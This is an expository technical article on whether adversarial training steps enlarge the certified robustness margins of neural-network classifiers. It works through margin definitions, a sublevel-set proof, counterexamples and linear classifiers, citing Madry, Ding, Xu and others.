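# Whether adversarial training steps guarantee larger certified robustness margins for classifiers

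## What a training step, a margin and a certificate are

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Most image classifiers are neural networks, and someone who knows the network can change the label it returns by altering an image so slightly that a person would hardly notice. Researchers call these altered inputs adversarial examples. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network labelled 95.2% of unaltered test images correctly, but 3.5% once an attacker could shift each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

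Two lines of work respond to this. In adversarial training, the network trains on altered images in place of the originals. Certification is the search for a mathematical proof that, for a given network and input, no alteration up to some size changes the label. The question is whether each step of adversarial training also enlarges the safety margin that a certificate can prove. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes adversarial training as a "margin-enlarging primitive" that tightens the paper's own certified guarantee. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, reports nearly the opposite. Adversarially trained networks resist the attacks they were trained against, but are "not amenable to strong robustness certificates". The two papers measure different things,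 which causes most of the confusion around the question.

### The classifier and the adversary

For an input $x$, a network with parameters $\theta$ computes one score per class, $z_1(x), \dots, z_K(x)$. These scores are the logits, and the predicted label is the class with the highest one. If the true class is $y$, the logit margin is

$$z_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} z_j(x),$$

which is positive when the prediction is correct. It is often handier to reverse the sign and treat the result as a loss. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, do so, and the margin loss $L$ is theirs:

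$$L(\theta, \delta) = \max_{j \neq y} z_j(x + \delta) - z_y(x + \delta).$$

Here $\delta$ is the adversary's change to the input. The prediction is correct where $L < 0$, and the decision boundary is the set where $L = 0$.

The adversary may pick any change $\delta$ from a perturbation set, usually the norm ball of all changes with norm at most $\varepsilon$. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, $\varepsilon$ limits the change to each pixel value separately, and under the $\ell_2$ norm it limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. Neither norm measures what people can see. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) still defends the norm ball, arguing that it makes the adversary's power explicit and reproducible.

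Training rarely uses $L$ itself. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true class. Written with logit differences, it is

$$\ell = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{z_j - z_y}\Big).$$

The largest term in the sum is $e^{L}$, so $\ell$ lies between $\log(1 + e^{L})$ and $\log(1 + (K-1)e^{L})$. With two classes these bounds coincide, and lowering one loss lowers the other. With three or more, one loss can fall while the other rises. If the true class scores 0 and its two rivals score −1 each, the cross-entropy is 0.55 and the logit margin is 1. Changing the rivals' scores to −0.8 and −5 lowers the cross-entropy to 0.38 but shrinks the logit margin to 0.8. Even without an adversary, a step can therefore improve $\ell$, the loss that training uses, and worsen $L$, the loss that defines the boundary.

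### The training step

Mądry and colleagues gave adversarial training its standard form, a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \ell(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the worst-case loss for one input. The expectation averages it over the data, and the outer minimization adjusts the parameters to make this average small.

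Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it by projected gradient descent, or PGD. The search starts at a random point in the perturbation set. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, moves a short way uphill, and projects the result back into the set if it has left:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi\big(\delta_t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta\, \ell(\theta, x + \delta_t, y))\big).$$

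On CIFAR-10 they ran 7 such moves per image during training. Calling the final perturbation $\hat\delta$, one adversarial training step with learning rate $\eta$ is then ordinary gradient descent at the altered input,

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta, x + \hat\delta, y),$$

averaged over however many images the batch contains. The step holds $\hat\delta$ fixed, although the worst perturbation may well move when $\theta$ changes. To justify this, Mądry and colleagues appeal to Danskin's theorem, a result about the slope of a maximum. They also admit that its assumptions fail for their networks: some of the layers have kinks, and PGD finds only approximate maximisers.

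In practice the method works well against attacks. The loss on PGD examples fell steadily during training, and the CIFAR-10 network ended with 45.8% accuracy under a 20-move PGD attack, compared with 3.5% for a normally trained network. Its accuracy on unaltered images was lower, at 87.3% compared with 95.2%.

### Three quantities called "margin"

One kind of margin is the worst-case logit margin over a fixed perturbation set, $-\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, \delta)$. It is a difference of scores, so it has the same units as the network's logits.

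The boundary distance is a length in input space, the size of the smallest perturbation that spoils a correct prediction:

$$d = \min \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that} \quad L(\theta, \delta) \ge 0.$$

Ding and colleagues use "margin" on its own only for this quantity. If the logits are continuous in the input, the worst-case logit margin is positive exactly when $d > \varepsilon$, so either quantity can be used to determine whether an input is safe at size $\varepsilon$. But a larger logit margin does not necessarily mean a larger distance, for instance when the scores vary rapidly close to the boundary, as Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023) point out in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*. The relationship between the two has to be measured empirically, and *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) measures the correlation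 between logit margin and boundary distance separately for each robust model it studies.

Then there is what a method can prove. A certified logit margin is a proven lower bound on the worst-case logit margin at a given $\varepsilon$, and a certified radius is a proven lower bound on $d$. Both depend on the method as well as on the network. Fazlyab and colleagues, for example, bound how fast each difference $z_y - z_j$ can change per unit of input, by a Lipschitz constant $L_{yj}$, and obtain the certified radius

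$$\min_{j \neq y} \frac{z_y(x) - z_j(x)}{L_{yj}} \le d.$$

Suppose a classifier's logit margin at some input is 3 and falls by 2 per unit of perturbation in the worst direction. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the worst-case logit margin is 1, and the boundary distance is 1.5. For the same classifier and input, a method that relies on a cruder bound of 4 per unit certifies a radius of only 0.75. At $\varepsilon = 1$, its lower bound on the logit margin is −1, which does not establish whether a perturbation can change the prediction.

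### Attacks bound the loss from below, certificates from above

PGD evaluates the loss at one point of the perturbation set. The maximum over the set is at least that large and may be larger. A certificate comes at the same maximum from the other side. A verifier, a program that looks for such proofs, computes for each rival class a number that $z_y - z_j$ cannot fall below anywhere in the set. Cross-entropy goes up when these differences go down, so inserting the proven minimum values into the loss gives a number that the true worst case cannot exceed. De Palma sets out both bounds, and together they read

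$$\ell(\theta, x + \hat\delta, y) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \ell(\theta, x + \delta, y) \;\le\; \bar\ell_{\text{cert}}.$$

Adversarial training lowers the loss on the perturbed inputs its attack finds, which is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Reducing this lower bound does not guarantee that the worst-case loss falls, let alone the upper bound that a certificate computes.

This also qualifies a claim by Mądry and colleagues that a small adversarial loss guarantees that no allowed attack will succeed. The claim is correct for the exact maximum loss, but it is a conjecture for the loss that PGD finds. Since $\ell \ge \log(1 + e^L)$, a worst-case cross-entropy below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ implies $L < 0$ on the whole perturbation set. Mądry and colleagues tested the conjecture by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses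 clustered tightly, with no outliers. They also conceded that isolated, much higher maxima could exist where gradient methods do not find them.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) later combined four attacks and ran them on over 50 published classifiers. In all but one case, accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10%. Mądry and colleagues also saw their digit classifier's accuracy fall from 93.2% to 89.3% when they gave their own PGD attack more moves and restarts.

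Certificates err in the opposite direction, because a verifier may fail to prove safety either when an adversarial example exists or when its bound is too loose. Exact verifiers can in principle distinguish the two cases, but the problem is NP-complete, and the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the network. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) notes that hard instances often remain unsolved within a reasonable computing budget. The usual summary figure is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which a verifier proves that the prediction is correct throughout the perturbation set. It is measured at one chosen $\varepsilon$ and does not show how far beyond $\varepsilon$ each input is safe.

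### Doubling the logits

A very simple change to a network separates the loss from the boundary. Take a classifier that is correct on the whole perturbation set around $x$, so that $\max_\delta L < 0$, and double all its logits by doubling the weights and biases of the last layer. Then

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} 2L(\theta, \delta) = 2 \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, \delta) < \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, \delta), \qquad \{2L = 0\} = \{L = 0\}.$$

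The worst-case loss goes down, and the boundary stays exactly where it was. The same holds for cross-entropy, because every exponent $z_j - z_y$ is negative and doubling makes it more so. With two classes and a worst-case logit margin of 1, the worst-case cross-entropy drops from 0.31 to 0.13, while $d$ does not change at all. (If the adversary can already cause a mistake inside the set, doubling makes the worst-case margin loss larger.)

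Gradient descent tends to enlarge a network's last layer. If the logits are multiplied by a factor $c$, the derivative of the cross-entropy at $c = 1$ is $\sum_j p_j (z_j - z_y)$, where $p_j$ is the probability that the network gives to class $j$. This is negative whenever the prediction is correct, so a small enough gradient step at a correctly classified worst perturbation always increases the norm of the last layer's parameters. Liu and Chan (2022), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness From The Perspective of Effective Margin Regularization*, identify this as one reason ordinary training leaves the boundary too close. They estimated the boundary distance by dividing the logit margin by the local slope of the logit difference, a linear approximation that doesn't prove any bound on the true distance. When they weakened the penalty on large weights from 0.01 to 0.0001 in a network trained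 normally on handwritten digits, accuracy on clean images rose from 96.5% to 98.3%, but the average estimated distance fell from 1.31 to 0.79 and accuracy under PGD fell from 48.4% to 4.7%.

In the same experiments, adversarial training with the penalty at 0.001 raised the average estimated distance on test images from 1.12 to 2.34. So a whole training run can push the boundary outwards on average. But a guarantee would have to cover every step, and the algebra above rules that out for steps in general.

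Large logits can also make the measurement unreliable. Croce and Hein examined a CIFAR-10 model whose logits were so large that the gradient of the cross-entropy came out as zero in almost every coordinate, so PGD had no direction to follow. Dividing the logits by a constant made the attack much more effective without changing any of the model's decisions.

Doubling a network's logits doubles its certified logit margin but leaves its certified radius unchanged. In the formula of Fazlyab and colleagues, the radius stays the same because the logit difference and its Lipschitz constant both double. Someone who reports the certified logit margin could announce a twofold gain for a network that is exactly as easy to fool, so the claim that training enlarges certified margins is meaningful only for the certified radius, or for certified logit margins at a fixed logit scale.

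### The four links

The step from "this update was an adversarial training step" to "the certified margin grew" passes through four claims:

1. The step lowers the worst-case loss, averaged over the batch or the data.
2. The gain on the average reaches each input, so that no single input ends up with a higher worst-case loss.
3. A lower worst-case loss at an input moves the decision boundary away from it.
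4. The method that issues the certificate proves a larger radius once the boundary has moved.

Doubling the logits satisfies the first two claims wherever the classifier is robustly correct, but it violates the third. Other failures occur only in other settings, and few settings test all four claims. With a single input, a gain on the average is a gain for that input. Where a formula gives the exact distance to the boundary, the certificate grows whenever that distance does. In a deep network trained on batches and certified by a verifier with loose bounds, any of the four claims can fail.

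## The sublevel-set argument for one input

Ding and colleagues worked out how the decision boundary moves when a training step lowers the worst-case loss of a single input. If the training $\varepsilon$ equals the input's distance $d$ from the boundary, the boundary moves away from the input. If the two differ, the boundary can move closer even though the loss has fallen. This happens even in linear classifiers with two parameters.

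### The proof

Fix one input and its label, and let an update change the parameters from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_1$. Write $\rho$ for the old worst-case margin loss, and assume that the update lowered it:

$$\rho = \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta_0, \delta) > \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta_1, \delta).$$

For any parameters $\theta$, let

$$r_\theta(\rho) = \min \{\|\delta\| : L(\theta, \delta) \ge \rho\}$$

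be the size of the smallest perturbation at which the loss reaches the level $\rho$ (infinite if no perturbation does).

Before the update, some perturbation of norm at most $\varepsilon$ has loss exactly $\rho$, because $\rho$ is the maximum over the ball. So $r_{\theta_0}(\rho) \le \varepsilon$. After the update, every perturbation in the ball has a loss strictly below $\rho$. Any perturbation that still reaches $\rho$ must lie outside the ball, so $r_{\theta_1}(\rho) > \varepsilon$. Together,

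$$r_{\theta_0}(\rho) \le \varepsilon < r_{\theta_1}(\rho).$$

The sublevel set $\{\delta : L(\theta, \delta) < \rho\}$ contains the whole ball after the update but did not before it.

The proof needs $L$ to be continuous in $\delta$ so that the maximum and minimum exist, and standard networks satisfy this. It uses no derivatives, so the loss may have kinks, and $\theta_1$ may come from a gradient step, a random search or a guess. The same proof works if $L$ is a certified upper bound on the loss instead of the true loss. Ding and colleagues prove the result by contradiction and state it with $\ge$ between the new and old values of $r$, but their argument also rules out equality.

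The inequality doesn't determine how much $r$ grows. If the worst-case loss fell by $\Delta$, and the new loss changes by at most $k$ per unit of perturbation, then a perturbation must extend at least $\Delta/k$ beyond the edge of the ball to reach the old level $\rho$, so $r_{\theta_1}(\rho) \ge \varepsilon + \Delta/k$. When $k$ is large, even a large drop in loss can increase this distance only slightly.

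### Where smoothness comes in

Smoothness matters for the premise that the loss fell. Mądry and colleagues rely on Danskin's theorem, which requires the loss to be continuously differentiable in the parameters. If this holds and the worst perturbation is unique, the loss gradient at that perturbation equals the gradient of the worst-case loss, so a small enough step against it lowers the worst-case loss.

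Networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, have kinks as functions of their parameters as well as of their input. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a more general version of the theorem that covers losses with such kinks. This version still requires the gradient at an optimal perturbation. At a perturbation that is good but not optimal, the gradient can be zero, in which case training stops even though the worst-case loss could still fall.

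When PGD finds only a local maximum, Mądry and colleagues shrink the perturbation set to a region where the perturbation it found is the worst, and apply Danskin's theorem there. The sublevel-set argument still works, because it applies to any closed part of the ball. After the step, no perturbation in the smaller region reaches the old level. But the nearest boundary point may be elsewhere in the ball, where this argument gives no information.

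### Three cases

The worst-case loss never falls as the radius $r$ of the perturbation set grows, since a larger ball contains every smaller one. It is negative until $r$ reaches the boundary distance, where it is zero. An update that satisfies the assumption lowers the worst-case loss at one radius, $r = \varepsilon$. If the boundary distance is $d_0$ before the update and $d_1$ after it, the boundary has moved away only if the new loss is negative at $r = d_0$. Theorem 3.1 of Ding and colleagues compares $\varepsilon$ with $d_0$.

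If $\varepsilon = d_0$, the old worst-case loss is $\rho = 0$. Every shorter perturbation leaves the prediction correct, and by continuity the loss cannot exceed zero at norm $d_0$. The boundary distance $d$ is by definition the norm of the smallest perturbation that reaches level 0, so $r_\theta(0) = d$. The general inequality becomes $d_0 = \varepsilon < d_1$, so the boundary has moved farther from the input.

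**If $\varepsilon < d_0$,** the whole ball is safe and $\rho$ is negative. A growing perturbation reaches a negative level no later than it reaches zero, so $r_\theta(\rho)$ is a lower bound on $d$. The update raised this lower bound:

$$r_{\theta_0}(\rho) \le \varepsilon < r_{\theta_1}(\rho) \le d_1.$$

The new distance therefore exceeds $\varepsilon$, but it may be smaller than the old one. If an input is already safe at $\varepsilon$, lowering its worst-case loss can reduce its distance but cannot make it unsafe at $\varepsilon$.

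**If $\varepsilon > d_0$,** the adversary can already succeed, and $\rho \ge 0$. Then $r_\theta(\rho)$ is an upper bound on $d$, because the loss must reach zero before it can reach a higher level, and raising this bound does not force $d$ to increase. The exception is an update that takes the worst-case loss from positive to negative in a single step, since the whole ball is then safe and $d_1 > \varepsilon > d_0$.

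Ding and colleagues sum up the case $\varepsilon < d_0$ by saying that adversarial training "maximizes a lower bound of the margin". The theorem does not guarantee the steady progress this suggests. The lower bound is defined for a particular level $\rho$, and every step starts from a new $\rho$ whose bound is again no larger than $\varepsilon$. Even after a thousand steps that each lower the worst-case loss, the theorem still guarantees only that $d > \varepsilon$.

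The equality $\varepsilon = d_0$ is also hard to maintain, because the distance differs from input to input and any step that increases it leaves the old $\varepsilon$ too small. Ding and colleagues therefore concluded that training should start with a small $\varepsilon$ and gradually increase it. On CIFAR-10, this made training succeed at a perturbation size where a fixed $\varepsilon$ had failed.

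### Two gradient steps that bring the boundary closer

The theorem allows $d$ to shrink. Both examples below use an exact gradient step on the worst-case margin loss, with the true worst perturbation, because a contrived update that lowers the loss would be a weak objection to adversarial training.

**Example A.** Take an input with a single feature, $x = -1.5$, and a two-class linear classifier whose margin loss is

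$$L = b + a(x + \delta) = b + a(\delta - 1.5), \qquad (a, b) = (1, -2.5).$$

Let $\varepsilon = 1$. The loss rises with $\delta$, so the worst perturbation is $\delta = 1$, and the worst-case loss is $-2.5 - 0.5 = -3$. The boundary is at $\delta = 4$, well outside the perturbation set.

The derivatives of $L$ at $\delta = 1$ are $-0.5$ with respect to $a$ and $1$ with respect to $b$, so a step of size 0.4 changes the parameters to $(1.2, -2.9)$. The worst-case loss falls to $-2.9 - 0.6 = -3.5$. The lower bound in the theorem grows because the smallest perturbation that reaches the old level of $-3$ goes from 1 to 1.42, but the actual distance to the boundary shrinks to $1.5 + 2.9/1.2 \approx 3.92$.

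This happens because the feature value $x + \delta$ is negative at the worst perturbation ($-0.5$) and positive at the boundary ($2.5$), so a steeper slope $a$ lowers the loss at the first point and raises it at the second. The step also lowers $b$, which lowers the loss at both points, but not by enough to offset the increase at the boundary. Repeating the step lowers the worst-case loss by 0.5 each time, without limit, while the boundary distance gradually decreases towards 3.5.

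**Example B.** Here $x = -5$, $(a, b) = (1, 4)$ and $\varepsilon = 8$, so $L = b + a(\delta - 5)$. The classifier labels the unaltered input correctly, with loss $-1$, but the boundary is only 1 away. The worst perturbation, $\delta = 8$, gives a loss of 7.

The derivatives there are 3 for $a$ and 1 for $b$, and a step of size 0.02 gives $(a, b) = (0.94, 3.98)$. The worst-case loss falls from 7 to 6.8, and the boundary moves from 1 to $5 - 3.98/0.94 \approx 0.77$. In this case, the quantity that the theorem guarantees will grow is an upper bound on $d$. It rises from 8 to 8.21, which doesn't help an input whose boundary is less than 1 away.

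Three more steps of the same kind lower the worst-case loss to 6.2 and raise the loss on the unaltered input to 0.12. The classifier now misclassifies the unaltered input, even though each of the four steps lowered the worst-case loss. Further steps would eventually make the whole perturbation set safe, because each one also lowers $b$ by 0.02 and the slope eventually stays near zero. Example B therefore refutes the claim about a single step but is not evidence against a long training run on this input.

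### The gradient of the boundary distance

Smaller steps would not have helped in either example, because the direction was wrong. Seeing this requires the derivative of $d$ with respect to the parameters, which Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) obtain in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* by following the nearest boundary point as the parameters change continuously.

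Let $\delta^*$ be the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary, and let a dot denote the rate of change in time. Because $\delta^*$ stays on the boundary, the loss at it stays zero:

$$\nabla_\delta L \cdot \dot\delta^* + \nabla_\theta L \cdot \dot\theta = 0.$$

Because $\delta^*$ is the shortest such perturbation, the boundary touches the norm ball of radius $d$ there, so the gradient of the norm and the gradient of the loss point the same way. The gradient of an $\ell_p$ norm always has length 1 in the dual norm $\ell_q$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. It follows that $\dot d = \nabla_\delta L \cdot \dot\delta^* / \|\nabla_\delta L\|_q$, and the first equation turns this into

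$$\nabla_\theta d = -\frac{\nabla_\theta L(\theta, \delta^*)}{\|\nabla_\delta L(\theta, \delta^*)\|_q}.$$

The $\ell_\infty$ norm has corners of its own, and Xu and colleagues prove that case separately, with the same result for $q = 1$.

An adversarial training step moves the parameters along $-\nabla_\theta L(\theta, \hat\delta)$, where $\hat\delta$ is the worst perturbation in the set. Inserting this into the formula gives, for a small learning rate $\eta$,

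$$d_1 - d_0 \approx \eta\, \frac{\nabla_\theta L(\theta_0, \delta^*) \cdot \nabla_\theta L(\theta_0, \hat\delta)}{\|\nabla_\delta L(\theta_0, \delta^*)\|_q}.$$

The boundary moves away from the input when the inner product of the parameter gradients at the two perturbations is positive, and closer when it is negative. In example A the gradients are $(2.5, 1)$ at the boundary and $(-0.5, 1)$ at the worst perturbation, with inner product $-0.25$. In example B they are $(-4, 1)$ and $(3, 1)$, with inner product $-11$. Whether a step on one input increases or decreases its margin therefore depends on how similarly the network's parameters affect the loss at two points, one on the boundary and the other usually at the edge of the perturbation set.

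### Taking the gradient at the boundary

If $\hat\delta$ and $\delta^*$ coincide, the inner product is a squared length and cannot be negative. Ding and colleagues' max-margin adversarial training (MMA) uses this idea. It finds the shortest successful perturbation $\delta^*$ for the current parameters and does gradient descent on the loss there. In effect, every input gets its own $\varepsilon$, equal to its current boundary distance.

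Applied to the two examples, such a step moves the boundary the right way. It also raises the worst-case loss at the fixed $\varepsilon$, since the inner product is the same from either side. (For example A the table uses a smaller step size at the boundary, as 0.4 would flatten the slope to zero and remove the boundary altogether.)

| Example | Gradient taken at | Step size | Worst-case loss at fixed $\varepsilon$ | Boundary distance |
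|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | worst perturbation, $\delta = 1$ | 0.4 | −3 → −3.5 | 4 → 3.92 |
| A | boundary, $\delta = 4$ | 0.1 | −3 → −2.975 | 4 → 4.97 |
| B | worst perturbation, $\delta = 8$ | 0.02 | 7 → 6.8 | 1 → 0.77 |
| B | boundary, $\delta = 1$ | 0.02 | 7 → 7.22 | 1 → 1.31 |

Ding and colleagues justify the method with two propositions. Proposition 2.1 covers smooth losses. It assumes that $\delta^*$ is unique, that the norm and the loss are twice continuously differentiable near it, and that a matrix of second derivatives, bordered by the gradient of the loss, has full rank. Under these assumptions, the gradient of $d$ is a multiple of $\nabla_\theta L(\theta, \delta^*)$. The multiple must be negative for descent on the loss to increase the distance. The formula in the proposition lacks this minus sign, but the sign follows from the paper's own first-order condition, and the corrected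 formula matches the one given by Xu and colleagues.

The rank condition ensures that $\delta^*$ moves smoothly as the parameters change. For the Euclidean norm, it means that the loss must have a nonzero slope at the boundary, and that the boundary must not curve around the input exactly as tightly as the sphere of radius $d$ in any direction. Otherwise a tiny change in the parameters could move the nearest point a long way along the boundary. Uniqueness rules out a related problem, in which two boundary points are equally near and a step that pushes one away brings the other closer.

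Proposition 2.1 does not cover the $\ell_\infty$ norm or ReLU networks, which together account for much of what is used in practice. The boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces that meet at corners, and a corner that points towards the input tends to be the nearest point, so the kinks are too common to ignore. Proposition 2.2 handles ReLU networks, again with a unique $\delta^*$, but concludes only that the loss at $\delta^*$ falls along some direction in parameter space and that a suitable step in that direction increases $d$. The detailed version in the appendix also assumes that the parameters are not already at a local minimum, and its last part is the sublevel-set argument with $\varepsilon = d_0$. The proposition does not establish that the gradient an ordinary training program computes at a kink gives such a direction.

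Both results concern small steps. Suppose the nearest part of the boundary is at distance 1 and another part is at 1.01. The nearest point is unique, but a moderate step might push the first part out to 1.1 and pull the second in to 0.9. The loss at the old $\delta^*$ would fall, but the worst-case loss over the ball of radius 1 would rise, so the premise of the sublevel-set argument would not hold.

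Finding $\delta^*$ is hard too. Ding and colleagues run PGD at a trial length, then search along the direction it found for the point where the loss crosses zero. This gives a point on the boundary, though not necessarily the nearest one. Xu and colleagues use an attack designed to find near boundary points, and show that their formula also holds for a locally nearest point. The formula then gives the speed of that stretch of the boundary, though another stretch may be closer. For the Euclidean norm, they count a point as good if its logit margin is within 0.1 of zero and the loss gradient there is roughly aligned with the perturbation (cosine above 0.8). They report that the attack finds such points for over 90% of correctly classified inputs.

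*Does simple trump complex?* (Brooks, Davel and Mouton, 2025) describes an earlier method by Elsayed and colleagues that avoids the search and takes less computation. Like Liu and Chan's method, it estimates $d$ by dividing the logit margin by the local slope, but to save computation it treats the slope as a constant when computing the gradient. In example A the estimate is exact, $4/1 = 4$, but holding the slope constant gives a gradient of $(1.5, -1)$, whereas the true gradient of $d$ is $(-2.5, -1)$. A step of size 0.1 along the simplified gradient shortens the distance from 4 to 3.76. The simplification would do no harm at the boundary, where the logit margin is zero and changes in the slope therefore don't affect the gradient.

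### What cross-entropy changes

Everything so far used the margin loss $L$. Replacing it with cross-entropy changes nothing in the argument when there are two classes. For more classes, Ding and colleagues connect the two losses through a soft version of the margin loss,

$$S = \log \sum_{j \ne y} e^{z_j} - z_y, \qquad L \le S \le L + \log(K-1),$$

which replaces the highest rival score by a smoothed maximum over all rivals. They show that cross-entropy and $S$ have gradients in the same direction and conclude that adversarial training with cross-entropy "approximately" maximizes a lower bound on $d$ when $\varepsilon$ is small enough.

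For a single input, cross-entropy equals $\log(1 + e^S)$, which is strictly increasing in $S$, so the two have the same worst perturbations and the same sublevel sets. The sublevel-set argument therefore applies to cross-entropy without approximation, but the boundary is now the set where $S = 0$, on which the network gives the true class a probability of exactly one half. The distance to this soft boundary, $d_{\text{soft}}$, is at most $d$ because $L \le S$.

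If $\varepsilon = d_{\text{soft}}$ and the worst-case cross-entropy falls, $d_{\text{soft}}$ grows, but $d$ may shrink. If $\varepsilon \le d_{\text{soft}}$, the same fall guarantees that the new $d$ exceeds $\varepsilon$. With ten classes, an input always meets this condition when its worst-case logit margin is above $\log 9 \approx 2.2$. Xu and colleagues narrow the gap between the two boundaries by scaling the scores inside the smoothed maximum. Their factor of 5 reduces the threshold from 2.2 to 0.44. They write that increasing the soft distance will also increase the exact one, but this does not follow, since a lower bound can rise while the quantity it bounds falls.

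Between the two boundaries, where $d_{\text{soft}} < \varepsilon < d$, a safe input is not even guaranteed to stay safe. For example, a classifier might have three classes and scores that do not vary over the perturbation set. The true class scores 0, and its rivals score $-0.1 + t$ and $-0.1 - 3t$, where $t$ is the only parameter and starts at 0. The logit margin is 0.1 throughout the set, so the input is safe. A gradient step of size 0.5 on the cross-entropy raises $t$ to 0.32, because the second rival's score falls faster than the first's rises. The worst-case cross-entropy falls from 1.03 to 0.95, but the first rival now scores 0.22, so the classifier misclassifies every point in the set, including the unaltered input.

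Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that an attack that maximises cross-entropy can also miss an existing adversarial example. Following their construction with ten classes, suppose that at one perturbation the network gives the true class a probability of 11%, one rival 9% and the other eight 10% each. At another, it gives the true class 49% and a single rival 51%. The cross-entropy is 2.21 at the first perturbation and 0.71 at the second, so the attack picks the first, even though only the second is misclassified.

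Robey and colleagues propose that the attacker maximise the margin loss, searching separately for each rival class, and that the network minimise cross-entropy at the resulting perturbation. If the attacker finds the exact maximum and it is positive, the perturbation is an adversarial example. If the exact maximum is zero or below, they prove that no adversarial example exists in the set, counting ties as correct. This fixes the attack, but a training step can still cause a misclassification. In the three-class example, the scores are the same at every perturbation, so maximising the margin loss would lead to the same gradient step, and the input would still end up on the wrong side of the boundary.

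## Linear classifiers

A two-class linear classifier multiplies each feature of the input $x$ by a weight, adds up the results to get a score $\langle w, x \rangle$, and predicts class $+1$ if the score is positive and $-1$ if it is negative. An exact formula gives the distance from $x$ to the boundary, so a certificate reflects every movement of the boundary and the fourth link always holds. The classifiers below have no bias term (the constant $b$ that let the boundary move closer in example A), so their boundary always passes through the origin. For these classifiers, with one input and Euclidean perturbations, a moderate adversarial training step provably never reduces the distance. The result can fail with a second input or under the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

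### The exact distance

Let $y$ be the true class, $+1$ or $-1$. The logit margin is $y\langle w, x\rangle$, and a perturbation $\delta$ changes it by $y\langle w, \delta\rangle$. By the definition of the dual norm $\|\cdot\|_*$, a perturbation of norm at most $\varepsilon$ can lower it by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, and some perturbation achieves exactly that. The worst-case logit margin is therefore

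$$m = y\langle w, x\rangle - \varepsilon\|w\|_*.$$

The adversary first succeeds when this reaches zero, so a correctly classified input has boundary distance

$$d = \frac{y\langle w, x\rangle}{\|w\|_*}.$$

The Euclidean norm is its own dual, and the dual of $\ell_\infty$ is $\ell_1$, the sum of the absolute values. If $w = (3, 4)$ and $x = (2, 1)$ with class $+1$, the logit margin is 10. The distance from $x$ to the decision boundary is $10/5 = 2$ in the Euclidean norm and $10/7 \approx 1.43$ in the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

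The score changes by at most $\|w\|_*$ per unit of perturbation, and this Lipschitz constant is exact, so the certified radius of Fazlyab and colleagues equals the distance $d$ to the decision boundary. The same holds for a linear classifier with more than two classes, where $d$ is the distance to the nearest boundary with another class.

For the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the worst perturbation moves every feature by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, using the logistic loss $\log(1 + e^{-y\langle w, x\rangle})$, which is cross-entropy with two classes. The classifier's error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% when this perturbation moved each pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

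They also compared adversarial training with a penalty on large weights. The worst-case loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, so the term $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ sits inside the loss, whereas an ordinary penalty is added outside it. The difference shows in the gradient. Adversarial training multiplies the gradient of $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ by the slope of the loss,

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{1 + e^{m}},$$

which goes to zero as the input becomes safer. An ordinary penalty keeps shrinking the weights however low the loss is. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, prove what follows from this. Let $\gamma$ be the largest distance that a linear classifier can give to all training inputs at once. If $\varepsilon < \gamma$, the worst-case loss can get as close to zero as one likes, but only if the weights grow without limit. If $\varepsilon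 > \gamma$, there is a single best weight vector of finite length, and clean training with a suitable norm penalty would find the same one.

### One input and Euclidean perturbations

Take one correctly classified input and the Euclidean norm. The worst perturbation is $-y\varepsilon w/\|w\|$, so an adversarial training step with learning rate $\eta$ is

$$w' = w + \eta\lambda\Big(yx - \varepsilon\frac{w}{\|w\|}\Big) = \Big(1 - \frac{\eta\lambda\varepsilon}{\|w\|}\Big)w + \eta\lambda\, yx.$$

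Suppose $\eta\lambda\varepsilon \le \|w\|$. Neither coefficient is negative, so $w'$ points between $w$ and $yx$, and its angle with $yx$ is no larger than before. The boundary distance is $\|x\|$ times the cosine of this angle, so it cannot shrink. It grows unless $w$ already points along $yx$, in which case the distance is already at its maximum, $\|x\|$. Because $\lambda < 1$ for the logistic loss, any learning rate up to $\|w\|/\varepsilon$ satisfies the assumption.

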